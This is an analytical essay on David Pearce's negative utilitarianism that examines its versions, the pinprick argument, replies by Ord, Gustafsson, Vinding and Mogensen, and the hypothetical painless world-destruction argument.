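# David Pearce on negative utilitarianism, the pinprick argument and the painless end of the world

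## What Pearce's negative utilitarianism says

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, whereas in classical utilitarianism it is the one that leaves the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. David Pearce, a British philosopher born in 1959, is one of the few who defend negative utilitarianism. In 1998 he and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, which promotes the use of technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), Pearce argues for using biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, and he sets out the ethics behind this programme in a short section headed "Why Be Negative?"

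Critics raise two main objections to negative utilitarianism. The pinprick argument is that the view implies that no world at all would be better than a blissful world containing one trivial pain. The world destruction argument is that anyone able to end all life painlessly would have a duty to do so. Negative utilitarianism has several versions, and the strength of each objection depends on the version.

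### Where the name comes from

The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed the principle, though he did not mean to found a moral theory. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make a man happier who is doing well anyway. He denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. Instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number, he proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Toby Ord stresses in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that Popper was drawing up principles for public policy, and that he listed this one with two others, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny.

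The name comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply in the journal *Mind* written to refute the theory. Smart took Popper's principle as a standard of right action and objected that it would oblige a ruler with a painless doomsday weapon to use it. He granted that a negative principle has some use in politics, because people agree on evils more readily than on goods. According to Ord, Popper answered that Smart's conclusion would follow from such a standard, but that he had offered only a rule of thumb for policy. Popper was therefore not a negative utilitarian.

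Some catalogues, including Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, credit the reply, *Negative utilitarianism* (1958), to J. J. C. Smart, the better-known utilitarian, but his brother R. N. Smart wrote it. The text is signed R. N. Smart, University of London, and Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The World Destruction Argument*, names him as the author and J. J. C. only as a later supporter of the argument. The mistake is understandable because J. J. C. Smart repeated the argument in a 1973 book and later published his own paper titled *Negative Utilitarianism* (1989).

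### Four versions and three worlds

Versions of negative utilitarianism differ in how much happiness counts against suffering. On absolute negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson and Vinding call "strong", only suffering counts. On lexical negative utilitarianism, happiness counts only when choosing between outcomes with equal suffering. On the lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh suffering only up to a certain severity. On a weighted version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but relieving suffering gets more weight.

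Three simple worlds with invented numbers illustrate the differences. The empty world contains no happiness or suffering. The mild world contains 10 units of happiness and no suffering. The mixed world contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering.

| View | Ranking, best first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | mixed, mild, empty | balances of 999, 10 and 0 |
| Absolute | empty and mild tie, then mixed | suffering of 0, 0 and 1 |
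| Lexical | mild, empty, mixed | least suffering first, then happiness breaks the tie |
| Lexical threshold, suffering below the threshold | mixed, mild, empty | ordinary trading applies |
| Lexical threshold, suffering beyond it | mild, empty, mixed | no happiness can make up for the 1 |
| Weighted, suffering counts 10 times | mixed, mild, empty | scores of 990, 10 and 0 |
| Weighted, suffering counts 2,000 times | mild, empty, mixed | scores of 10, 0 and −1,000 |

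The threshold view has two rows because the number 1 does not show how severe the suffering is. In the weighted version, the mild world overtakes the mixed one when the multiplier exceeds 990, and the empty world does too when it exceeds 1,000. The mild world ranks above the empty one at every multiplier, so increasing the multiplier moves the ranking towards the lexical one but never produces the tie between these two worlds found in the absolute version.

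The example assumes that happiness and suffering can be measured in units on the same scale, and Ord doubts that a weighted view can justify this assumption. If the units are defined by moral importance, a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If they are defined by contribution to a person's own well-being, the view must condemn some trades that leave that person better off. The absolute and lexical versions don't need an exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

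### Which version Pearce holds

In 1995 Pearce wrote that negative utilitarianism does not deny the value of making happy people happier. On this view, only acts that tend to reduce or eliminate suffering have value "in a distinctively moral sense", and pleasure has "no inherent moral value". He added that, from a purely ethical standpoint, it would not matter if nothing had ever existed. On this absolute version of negative utilitarianism, the empty world and the mild one are therefore morally equal. A person may still prefer the mild world for reasons that Pearce does not count as moral.

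Pearce hosts the 2015 *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, which lists him as a proponent of the lexical version, but he did not write it. A closing note with his initials thanks its anonymous authors for permission to upload it. Part of the disagreement comes from the FAQ's loose definition of the lexical version, which conflates two ideas. One is that suffering takes strict priority over happiness. The other is that morality calls for relieving suffering but leaves the creation of pleasure optional, though good. Pearce could accept that creating pleasure is good but optional, but he could hardly accept the FAQ's inference that lexical negative utilitarians find it important to create new happy beings where this leaves the amount of suffering unchanged.

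Ord tentatively classes Pearce as a threshold theorist, based on a remark that no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz. But the absolute and lexical versions of negative utilitarianism have the same implication, so the remark doesn't show which version Pearce holds. Pearce also argued against a threshold in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, an essay he signed with his initials in 2005. There he considers a cut-off between trivial pain and real suffering, finds it "ad hoc", and says that systems which merely give extra weight to suffering "no longer embody pure NU".

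Pearce's later statements come from *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a question-and-answer thread on The Philosophy Forum. While defending laws that protect life, he writes that his view might be called indirect negative utilitarianism, but that it is "really just strict negative utilitarianism". The indirect kind pursues the least suffering by supporting rules and positive goals that others share. "Strict" here chiefly means that supporting such laws does not weaken the principle. The remark is weaker evidence on whether happiness may decide between outcomes with equal suffering. But he also writes in the thread that negative utilitarians want to abolish all experience below hedonic zero, the point on the scale of feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. That aim leaves no range of suffering that could count as tolerable under a threshold.

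The texts best support reading Pearce as an absolute negative utilitarian about what morality requires who also thinks happiness has non-moral value. If he lets that value decide whenever morality doesn't settle the choice, he will choose as a lexical negative utilitarian would, which may be why the FAQ uses the label "lexical".

Both versions rank the mixed world last despite its thousand units of happiness, so both face the pinprick argument. They differ over outcomes that contain no suffering. On the lexical version, a future of painless bliss is morally better than a lifeless universe, while on the absolute version the two are equally good. The FAQ likewise calls the abolition of suffering through science "an equally good outcome" to a painless end of the universe. Ord argues that if there is no obligation to increase happiness, a theory that judges acts only by their outcomes must also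 imply that destroying happiness is not wrong.

### His reasons

In 1995 Pearce argued that the happiness of some, however great, could not justify what others suffered in Auschwitz or outweigh the pain and despair that occur somewhere every second. He also held that there is nothing inherently wrong with a world without sentience, while suffering is "self-intimatingly wrong", meaning that anyone who suffers knows that it is bad. He thought comfortable readers underrate the point because people who feel well cannot properly recall how bad severe pain was.

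*Some thoughts on negative utilitarianism*, an early web essay, criticizes the Auschwitz passage as an argument from imagination. Even if no happiness we can imagine would outweigh the most suffering we can imagine, some happiness we can't imagine might. Ord similarly doubts our intuitions about scale, since people find it hard to feel any difference between the suffering of a million and of a billion. He adds that "justify" is a loaded word because it suggests a deliberate link between the atrocity and the happiness, and readers may recoil from that link rather than from the comparison of amounts. These replies undercut Pearce's inference, but his conclusion could still be true. If imagination fails at this scale, it also can't support the classical utilitarian's confidence that enough happiness would outweigh the suffering.

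The web essay's argument is stronger for small pains. Its author would feel greatly wronged if someone took away all the joy of a lifetime to prevent one stubbed toe. The essay also treats negativity as a matter of degree. A utilitarian may count a day's suffering as a million times more significant than its happiness, and the larger that factor is, the more often the utilitarian will agree with a negative utilitarian on practical questions. The author considers reducing suffering the main duty of present society, and so is close to Pearce in practice while rejecting his principle.

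Pearce's argument also leaves a gap, because a ban on trades between people does not rule out accepting pain for the sake of pleasure within one's own life. On the forum, Pearce calls enduring selves a "fiction". That would close the gap, because if nobody lasts from the moment of pain to the moment of pleasure, every trade is between different subjects. The FAQ gives the example of people who gladly cross hot sand barefoot to reach a cool sea. It asserts, without citing a survey, that people are less willing to operate a control board that creates the pain of hot sand in one place and the pleasure of the ocean in another. Someone could also agree that the self is not a deep further fact and still think that memory and continuity are enough for the pleasure of the swim to make up for the pain of the sand.

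In a shorter argument on the forum, Pearce starts from his own case. Agony and despair are inherently bad for him, and science suggests that he is not special, so they are bad for all sentient beings. This is a good argument for impartial concern, and a classical utilitarian could accept it. But the same reasoning applies to joy, and Pearce's theory of value makes the parallel hard to resist. In the same chapter of his book, he compares value to redness, a real property of certain experiences, and concludes that the blissful states of our descendants will be "inherently more valuable" than ours. He even suggests that they may be self-intimatingly valuable, using the same word he had used for the wrongness of suffering. His case for the asymmetry must therefore rest on the claim that a joy that never occurs is a problem for nobody, while an agony that occurs is a problem for somebody. A classical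 utilitarian will reject that claim.

According to the 2005 BLTC Research essay, some suffering is so extreme that it can "compel assent to NU" (negative utilitarianism), whatever the sufferer believed before. But a belief that pain forces on someone may still be false, and Pearce himself gives reasons for caution. He warns in the same essay that moral intuitions may be deep only in the sense of being strongly felt, since natural selection shaped them to serve our genes. He also expects that the superhappy minds of the future may be unable to take negative utilitarianism seriously. Their disbelief should count as evidence against the view if the conviction of people in agony counts as evidence for it.

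A more promising argument treats the testimony of sufferers as evidence. Sufferers know how bad experience can get, and other people should revise their estimates accordingly. But sufferers learn only that this agony must stop and that no pleasure they know of would make up for it. That supports a threshold view, which Pearce rejects, and is not evidence about pinpricks.

Evolution gives a further reason for caution. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* presents, in order to answer it, the objection that a deadly injury typically reduces an animal's reproduction more than a success increases it. Evolved creatures would then plausibly feel suffering more strongly than pleasure, even if the best possible pleasure would match the worst possible pain. Pearce can't easily dismiss this objection, because he expects engineered joys beyond anything people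 can now feel, and nobody in agony today can compare their pain with those joys.

### Contentment instead of intensity

The FAQ argues for the view differently, using an approach it calls Buddhist and credits to a then forthcoming paper by Gloor and Mannino. Classical utilitarianism treats any pleasure short of the maximum as something to improve on, perhaps at the cost of someone's suffering. The FAQ objects that this compares experiences from the outside, when from the inside a state is a problem only if it bothers whoever has it. On this account, suffering is an immediate, unreflective wish for one's present conscious state to end or change, so itches, boredom and cravings count as very mild suffering. Any state without such a wish is perfect, which makes calm meditation as good as ecstasy. According to the FAQ, people think otherwise because everyday life nearly always contains some discomfort,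 such as thirst or tight shoes, which intense pleasure makes them forget.

The FAQ responds to a case of Ord's in which a joyful utopia without suffering is about to sink to a level where its people's only pleasures are mild ones, muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent to this decline, and Ord calls the theory "devastatingly callous" for it. The FAQ accepts the indifference but denies that the decline is a catastrophe. It argues that missing the old joys would be suffering and would count, but that if nobody misses them, nothing has gone wrong for anyone. This argument will persuade only those who already think that a person cannot be worse off without minding it.

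In another of its examples, a more modest one, someone lies half asleep and perfectly comfortable two hours before the alarm. A pill at the far end of the house would bring two hours of intense pleasure, which the person would then forget. Staying in bed does not seem irrational, which is good evidence that contentment can be enough, but not that the pleasure would have had no value.

Pearce shares the aim of a life without suffering but disputes the link between suffering and desire. He writes on the forum that the happiest people tend to have the most desires, while depressed people often lack motivation. He always wants to beat his chess program and always loses, but he suffers from this only when his mood is already dark. A defender of the FAQ could reply that wanting to win a game is different from wanting one's present experience to end. Even so, Pearce hopes for a future of intense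 and highly motivated joy, and the contentment account gives no reason to prefer that to a life of muzak and potatoes.

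## The pinprick argument

In the 2005 BLTC Research essay, Pearce calls the pinprick argument a more serious challenge to the coherence of negative utilitarianism than the world destruction argument. He asks whether a lifeless universe would be better than one in which a single pinprick was the only bad thing anyone ever felt.

1. Any world that contains suffering is worse than no world, however much happiness it also contains.
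2. A pinprick is suffering.
3. So a blissful world with a single pinprick in it is worse than no world.
4. That conclusion is absurd.
5. So the first premise, which negative utilitarians accept, is false.

The pinprick argument compares two complete histories, one with life and one without, and does not involve killing anyone. Knutsson likewise separates the objection that negative utilitarianism gives trivial pains too much weight from the objection that it would justify killing everyone. Someone could answer the second objection well and still have no answer to the first.

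The absolute and lexical versions both include the first premise. In a May 2025 interview, Pearce accepted the label "lexical", which he said he had learned only from Wikipedia, but he added that preventing and abolishing experience below hedonic zero "is all that ethically matters". The label makes no difference here, because the two versions differ only when worlds contain equal suffering, and a world with a pinprick contains more suffering than one without.

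In Ord's version, someone in a joyful utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the pleasure of smelling the rose already makes up for the pain. Lexical negative utilitarianism would require reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick. A negative utilitarian can say of an empty world that nobody is there to miss the bliss, but in Ord's version everyone is still there, and the person spared the prick loses as much as the rest.

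### The replies Pearce considers

A negative utilitarian could deny the second premise by arguing that a pinprick may be pain without suffering, since it lacks the emotional distress of bone cancer, bereavement or torture. Pearce finds this ad hoc. He asks where pain turns into suffering, who decides, and why the fate of a world should depend on a conventional point on a scale. A vague boundary can still be real, so his questions don't refute the distinction. But the distinction would not help much, because a critic can replace the pinprick with one second of mild distress.

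Another reply is that talk of pinpricks trivialises the subject. Pearce writes that about 800,000 people kill themselves each year and that tens of millions live with severe depression or chronic nerve pain, and he contrasts this with the "genteel conventions" of a philosophy seminar. He concedes that the accusation may be true but still leaves the theory's coherence in doubt. He is right, because a principle that ranks all possible worlds has to rank the simple imaginary ones too. The complaint does show that the disagreement has little bearing on the actual world, where both sides will agree that there is far worse suffering than pinpricks to deal with.

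A third option is to give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. Pearce admits that this sounds more plausible, but he calls such views messy because they need a common measure for suffering and well-being, and he says they are no longer pure negative utilitarianism. Lack of purity is a weak objection, because it counts against a weighted view only if there is some independent reason to want the pure theory, and the pinprick argument is a reason not to want it.

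The last reply is to accept the conclusion. Pearce applies the charge of trivialising to the negative utilitarian here, because someone who would give up a world to avoid a pinprick makes a serious moral concern look silly. He expects almost everybody to treat this reply as a reductio ad absurdum, a proof that the theory is false because it leads to absurdity. He endorses none of the four replies. His defence depends on doubting the intuition behind the fourth step and arguing that classical utilitarians have the same problem.

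### Evolved intuitions on both sides

Pearce sees no reason to trust intuition more in ethics than in folk physics, the everyday beliefs about matter and motion that science has had to correct. He gives a more specific reason for distrust in the 2025 interview, where he says that most people feel the good in life outweighs the bad "for evolutionary reasons". This kind of explanation also fits intuitions about the pinprick well. Animals that refused every small pain on the way to food or a mate would have left few descendants, so natural selection would have favored a tendency to disregard small pains whether or not they matter morally.

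But evolution also explains the intuitions behind Pearce's own view, since natural selection would have made agony feel unbearable whether or not any joy could make up for it. If an evolutionary origin discredits a moral intuition, then neither Pearce's horror at Auschwitz nor the critic's impatience about pinpricks counts as evidence.

Pearce could answer that sufferers know directly that suffering is bad, so they need no intuition about it. But the pain people know directly when they prick a thumb hardly matters.

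Pearce urges caution about comparing the strength of pain and pleasure. He mentions starving rats that will not cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. He regards pleasure as a corrupting influence that leads people to accept a life full of pain, and he doesn't conclude that the rats' pleasure is worth the shocks. But if being strongly drawn to pleasure is no evidence of its value, then being strongly repelled by pain is not, by itself, evidence that pain matters more.

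### The balanced world

In the BLTC Research essay, Pearce makes a counter-charge against classical utilitarianism. He imagines a godlike being who follows the theory and can save or end the world. The being adds up all pleasures and pains and finds them finely balanced. One more pinprick would then seem to require ending the world, and Pearce asks whether a trivial pain can really matter so much under any scheme of values.

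Pearce gives no numbers, but suppose the world contains 1,000,000 units of happiness and 1,000,000 of suffering. Its balance is 0, the same as that of an empty world. A pinprick of 1 unit lowers the balance to −1, so the classical utilitarian now prefers the empty world.

The parallel is limited. In the balanced world, the pinprick decides the classical utilitarian's verdict only because the two options were otherwise equal. After the pinprick they differ by a single unit, so two units of extra pleasure, perhaps the smell of a rose, would reverse the verdict. But in the blissful world of the original argument, a negative utilitarian prefers emptiness however much happiness the world contains.

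Pearce's example does show, uncomfortably, that a classical utilitarian would give up a world with a million units of happiness because its suffering was very slightly greater. But that is a problem about ending worlds, and a classical utilitarian can face it while still treating pinpricks as minor.

### Two billion pinpricks

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, agrees with Pearce that many familiar objections to the theory have counterparts against classical utilitarianism and so do little to decide between the two. He therefore looks for a case without a counterpart and offers "Bliss versus Torture", in which the same people live equally long in both outcomes. In outcome A, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

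Suppose a pinprick is 1 unit of suffering, a century of torture is 1 billion, and there are two billion people. Outcome A, where everyone gets a pinprick, contains 2 billion units of suffering. Outcome B, where one person is tortured for a century, contains only 1 billion, so a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering must choose the torture. The lexical version gives the same answer because the totals are not tied. Gustafsson points out that A is more equal, contains less torture, is better for the worst-off, and is what everyone would strongly prefer.

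The case is worse for negative utilitarianism than the original argument in one way. The original argument shows that the theory ranks an empty world above a nearly perfect one. This case implies that a world with a tortured person in it is better than a world with many trivial pains, because the theory adds those pains across people until they exceed the enormous one.

Magnus Vinding, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, replied the next day in the Center's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He notes that "micro pain" would be a better term than "pinprick", since the experience is what counts. He mainly argues that the example works only against versions of negative utilitarianism on which small pains can add up to torture. A negative utilitarian who gives extreme suffering priority over any number of micro pains will choose A.

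Vinding also argues that classical utilitarians get this case right by accident. Suppose there is no bliss, and everyone in A has a neutral century followed by a minor pain. With the same numbers, the total is −2 billion for A and −1 billion for the torture, so the classical utilitarian chooses the torture too. A classical utilitarian can fairly answer that the bliss is no accident, since it is the main reason A is better. But Vinding has shown that both theories share the repugnant step of torturing one person to spare many people a trifle.

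Vinding then constructs his own case with two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a neutral century and then a micro pain. In the second, one person endures a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of micro pains, 50 years of matching micro pleasures, and two further micro pleasures at the end. With two billion people and each micro experience counted as 1 unit, the totals are −2 billion and about +3 billion, so classical utilitarianism recommends the torture for the sake of tiny pleasures. Gustafsson anticipated a case like this in a footnote, replying that anyone who finds the result unintuitive may be imagining pleasures too weak to match the pains. Vinding answers that this assumes the disputed claim that a small pleasure can cancel a small pain.

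Pearce cannot simply use Vinding's first reply. If small pains add up, he must choose outcome B. If they never add up to torture, he has drawn a line between trivial pain and agony, the kind of line he called ad hoc. Even with that line, he would still face the original argument, because he would still hold that no happiness makes up for one pinprick.

Contestabile's review of Ord describes another response, which lets happiness compensate for suffering within a life and counts only lives that are bad on the whole. On this view, everyone in outcome A has an excellent life, so the pinpricks add nothing to the total. Pearce cannot use this response while he regards enduring selves as a fiction.

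### A threshold as the repair

The lexical threshold view removes the absurdity by letting happiness outweigh pains as mild as a pinprick. One difficulty is where to put the threshold. Contestabile points out in a review of Ord that some Holocaust survivors fell into deep depression while others found new meaning in documenting what had happened, so a threshold that fits one person may not fit another.

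A more general difficulty applies even if everyone is alike. Ord imagines a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next one down, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. A happy year can make up for one pinprick, so enough happy years can make up for the agony.

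Ord says that to block this, a threshold theorist must accept that a barely noticeable increase in pain can make things infinitely worse, that one extra pinprick can do so, or that happiness has a ceiling beyond which more adds almost nothing. He finds all three claims hard to believe, though not quite as bad as what the absolute and lexical versions imply.

The forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* assigns numbers to the series. Five headaches of 99,999 units each are presumably worse than one of 100,000. By the same reasoning, 25 headaches of 99,998 units are worse than those five. After 99,900 such steps, the headaches are ordinary ones of 100 units, and their number is almost 70,000 digits long. Together they are worse than the single extreme headache, unless the reasoning fails at some step.

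Gustafsson targets the same weakness with a second example. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, but one person then feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. A threshold theorist must choose the second outcome.

Vinding offers two defences. One is to accept a sharp threshold and point out that nearly every theory has one. For example, a classical utilitarian thinks that a barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral states. The comparison is imperfect, because neutral states have no value to add up, while pains just below the threshold are bad and still never add up to one just above it. Pearce also has a threshold, at hedonic zero, because the lexical version gives happiness some value but ranks the faintest displeasure above any quantity of it. His threshold is less arbitrary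 than one drawn somewhere among the pains, since it marks the point where experience becomes bad, but it makes the jump more extreme.

Vinding's other defence is that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp boundary between them. But if every step down the series is a change for the worse, the conclusion about ordinary headaches follows with or without a boundary. A defender of this view therefore has to say that somewhere in the middle, it stops being clearly true that more people with slightly milder pain is worse, even though it doesn't become false at any single step.

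The series also shows why someone might accept the pinprick conclusion. Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, responded to *Against Negative Utilitarianism* in December 2021. He finds it more obvious that creating a thousand extremely blissful people can't justify one person's torture than that pleasure can outweigh a pinprick. Anyone who thinks that no amount of bliss could justify torture, and who also trusts the small steps, has to deny that happiness can outweigh even a pinprick. Tomasik's judgement alone doesn't lead to that conclusion, because a weighted view with a high enough multiplier also condemns torture for the sake of a thousand people.

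### From plausible axioms to a threshold

The philosopher Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold view about whole lives from principles that many people accept. His conclusion is that there is a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one to a population makes things worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. He needs three structural principles:

- Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
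- If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Adding the same unaffected people to both sides never changes a ranking.

He also needs two moral premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that enough lives not worth living, even if they fall just short, can always outweigh the good lives added with them.

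The first stage of the proof extends the first moral premise from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of barely bad lives. By the structural principles, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2*k* barely bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives and ten billion times *k* barely bad ones. That contradicts the premise, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

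The second stage starts with any population of wonderful lives. By the second moral premise, some number of barely bad lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it outweighs the wonderful lives too.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it appears to favour extinction, and he looks for a premise to reject. Rejecting the first structural principle helps little, because a weaker form of the conclusion still follows. Rejecting the third has the odd consequence, which Derek Parfit noticed, that research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children.

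Mogensen finds it more promising to reject the second moral premise, and Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory that does so. In the simplest theory of this type, each life has two scores, one for what is deeply important and one for lesser goods and bads, and the second score matters only when the first is tied. An excellent life might score (1, 0) and a barely bad one (0, −1). One excellent life plus a trillion barely bad ones then scores (1, −1 trillion), which is still better than an empty world at (0, 0). A tortured life at (−1, 0) would exactly cancel one excellent life, and adding a second excellent life would make the total better than an empty world. Thresholds can therefore keep trivial pain from outweighing great happiness, just as they can protect people in agony from trade-offs.

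Mogensen's proof doesn't answer the small-steps objection. His first moral premise already contains a jump between tortured and barely bad lives, so someone who distrusts such jumps will reject it. The proof also doesn't support Pearce on pinpricks, since a century of bliss with one pinprick is nothing like a tortured life.

### A small chance of a small pain

More than fifteen years after the essay, a commenter in an online discussion of existential risk asked Pearce how unlikely a tiny amount of suffering would have to be before a negative utilitarian would risk it for an otherwise splendid world, instead of choosing that everyone die. Pearce replied that he had never considered the question. He wrote that if he could be completely certain that negative utilitarianism is correct, the slightest risk of even trivial suffering would be too high. He then appealed to humility about whether the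 theory is true and said he would need to think more.

The first part of his answer follows from the theory, at least if it ranks risks by expected suffering. If a pinprick counts as one unit of suffering, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a pinprick has an expected value of a trillionth of a unit, while an empty world has an expected value of zero. The happiness at stake doesn't count, so choosing the splendid world would be wrong even if it turned out to contain no pain. Threshold views face a similar problem with small chances of torture, and Mogensen mentions Michael Huemer's objection that theories with such priorities cannot handle risk without absurd results.

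Humility changes the answer more than Pearce acknowledges. Suppose he is 99 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism, gives classical utilitarianism the remaining 1 per cent, and averages their verdicts on a common scale, a disputed method. A world with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering scores −1 on the first theory and 999 on the second, for a weighted average of 9. He should then prefer that world to an empty one even if the pinprick is certain. This in effect gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, and in 2005 he said that such weighted views were no longer pure negative utilitarianism. He could refuse to average, but he would then need another rule for deciding when a risk is small enough to take.

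## Would a negative utilitarian have to end the world?

Unlike the pinprick argument, the world destruction argument is about people who are already alive and someone who can painlessly end all life. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart calls this person a "benevolent world-exploder". His argument has six steps:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. If humanity survives, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die.
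3. A ruler can end the human race instantly and painlessly.
4. So the ruler has a duty to do it.
5. But doing it would be wicked.
6. So the first premise is false.

The fourth step needs a small correction, because animals would go on suffering without humans and might suffer more. The step follows if the ruler has a button that ends all sentient life painlessly, permanently and without warning.

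Smart thought that the theory was also wrong about single deaths. If only suffering counts, painlessly killing one person benefits the victim, and friends who mourn out of sympathy are irrational. He also considered whether Popper's separate principle against tyranny would rule out the ruler's act, but replied that people resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and a ruler who ended the world would leave no one to suffer later.

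The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the argument three years earlier, in *Fyra dygder* (1955). According to Knutsson (2017), in the online version of *The World Destruction Argument*, Hedenius directed it against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance certain evils. That view resembles the lexical threshold view, so moving from absolute negative utilitarianism to a threshold doesn't remove the problem. A threshold theorist can accept a world with pinpricks, but the actual future will almost certainly contain suffering beyond any plausible threshold.

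### Better, right and worth attempting

Someone may believe that a world without life would be better than the world as it is, without believing that ending life would be right. The second belief follows from the first only if outcomes alone determine what is right. Someone who thinks it would be right to press the imagined button may also still think that nobody should try to end life in reality, where no such button exists.

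Many people who prefer an empty world hold only the first of these beliefs. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies views by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, only the process can be bad, through suffering or early deaths. On further-loss views, the state is also bad, because it rules out future happiness, knowledge or art. On pro-extinctionist views, the state would be better than continuing to exist. Yet almost no pro-extinctionists favour killing everyone, and the philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if it results from people choosing not to have children.

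Equivalence theorists disagree about the painless button because the only harm it could cause is early death. Torres notes that their verdict may depend on whether they agree with Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies.

Pearce's view is hard to classify. He thinks an empty world is better than one with suffering, but no better than a populated world without it. In the BLTC Research essay, he writes that a negative utilitarian may privately believe it would have been better if the world had never existed, but that whether to end it is a separate issue. He is right to separate them. Suppose life has so far contained 1,000 units of suffering and will contain none from now on. A history without life would have been better by 1,000 units, but ending life today would prevent no suffering. Pearce adds that in modern physics past agony permanently occupies its place in space-time, so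 there would be some reason for regret even if all suffering were abolished.

The essay says explicitly that a negative utilitarian is "logically compelled to accept" that pressing the button would be right if it ended the world painlessly. Pearce is more evasive in the interview *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (2019). He imagines a critic asking whether he would press an OFF button, and says that he could reply that statements about what would happen in unreal circumstances are neither true nor false. But this reply would undermine his own theory too, because utilitarians of every kind have to compare what would happen if they acted differently. He ends by saying that he would "defer to the wisdom of the Buddha", which doesn't answer the question.

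Pearce wants the law to protect life, and he firmly rejects any real attempt to end the world because he thinks it could not be painless and would fail. These reasons don't apply to the imagined button, which is painless and certain to work.

A utilitarian might add that good people develop firm habits against killing and would never press the button. Knutsson points out that this does not change the theory's standard of right action. If pressing the button would have the best results, the theory implies that pressing it is right, even if a person with the best habits would refuse.

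### Omelas and its copy

Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. Some citizens learn of the child and leave. Pearce used the city to test how people feel about ending the world, in the same online discussion where he said that the slightest risk of trivial suffering would be too high. Given the chance to create an exact duplicate, New Omelas, he would decline, and he would also "painlessly retire" the original.

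The copy is meant to remove status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. From today onward, keeping Omelas and creating New Omelas would produce identical futures. If that future is worse than nothing, it seems we should refuse to create the copy and end the original. If it is better than nothing, we should keep the original and create the copy. Someone who would keep the city but not create another needs a better reason for the difference than familiarity.

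A better explanation is that the people of Omelas have plans, friends and a wish to go on living, while nobody is waiting to be born in New Omelas. Similarly, a couple may decide against having another child without having any reason to end the life of one they already have. The test exposes bias only if what already exists is the only important difference between the two cases, and the dispute is about whether people's wishes to live also matter. Negative utilitarians can reply that those wishes count only if thwarting them causes suffering. But they are then using their theory to interpret the example, so the example no longer supports it.

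Pearce's choice also leaves out rescuing the child. In Le Guin's story, freeing the child would destroy the city's prosperity and leave its people with ordinary griefs. Together, those griefs might involve more suffering than the child's torment. If so, a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering would prefer the child's continued torment to the rescue, and an empty city to either. Most people who recoil from Omelas want to free the child, so their reaction is not evidence that the city should end.

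Some defenders of views on which nothing has positive value of its own use a "cessation button" to make the comparison stricter. They imagine an outsider choosing whether a world of completely isolated lives should begin or stop at a given moment. Nobody grieves, nobody outside depends on these lives, and the choice doesn't affect the outsider. Even if the world is a near-perfect paradise in which one being will have one moment of discomfort, they accept that stopping it before that moment would be better. They suggest that the ordinary aversion to killing is unreliable here because real deaths involve fear, grief and loss to others.

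This may explain part of the aversion, but not the belief that people who want to live lose something by dying. The thought experiment rests on the assumptions that only experiences matter and that only outcomes make acts right. Showing what follows from those assumptions does not refute someone who thinks that killing is wrong for other reasons.

### Counting wishes and needs

Pearce tries to make negative utilitarianism take account of people's wishes. In the 2019 interview, he argues that if a policy would disappoint you even slightly, then other things being equal, negative utilitarianism does not recommend it, because disappointment is a form of suffering. This works for policies that people know about, but a button that ends life without warning would disappoint nobody, because no one would be left to feel disappointed.

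The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* describes a version of negative utilitarianism that minimises thwarted preferences instead of suffering, and counts what people would want if they were fully informed. Most people want to go on living and want others to live after them, so on this version ending the world would be a great evil, even if it were painless. One could object that the dead have no preferences left to thwart, but the reply is that death violates the wish to live rather than just removing it.

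That reply leads to an odd case. Suppose the inscriptions on ancient graves show that the dead wanted their remains sent to the moon. If a wish can count after its owner has died, it seems we should pay for the trip. According to the FAQ, such a wish would probably rest on false beliefs, so the dead would not have held it if they had been fully informed. If they would still have held it, at least one form of the view would require us to grant it.

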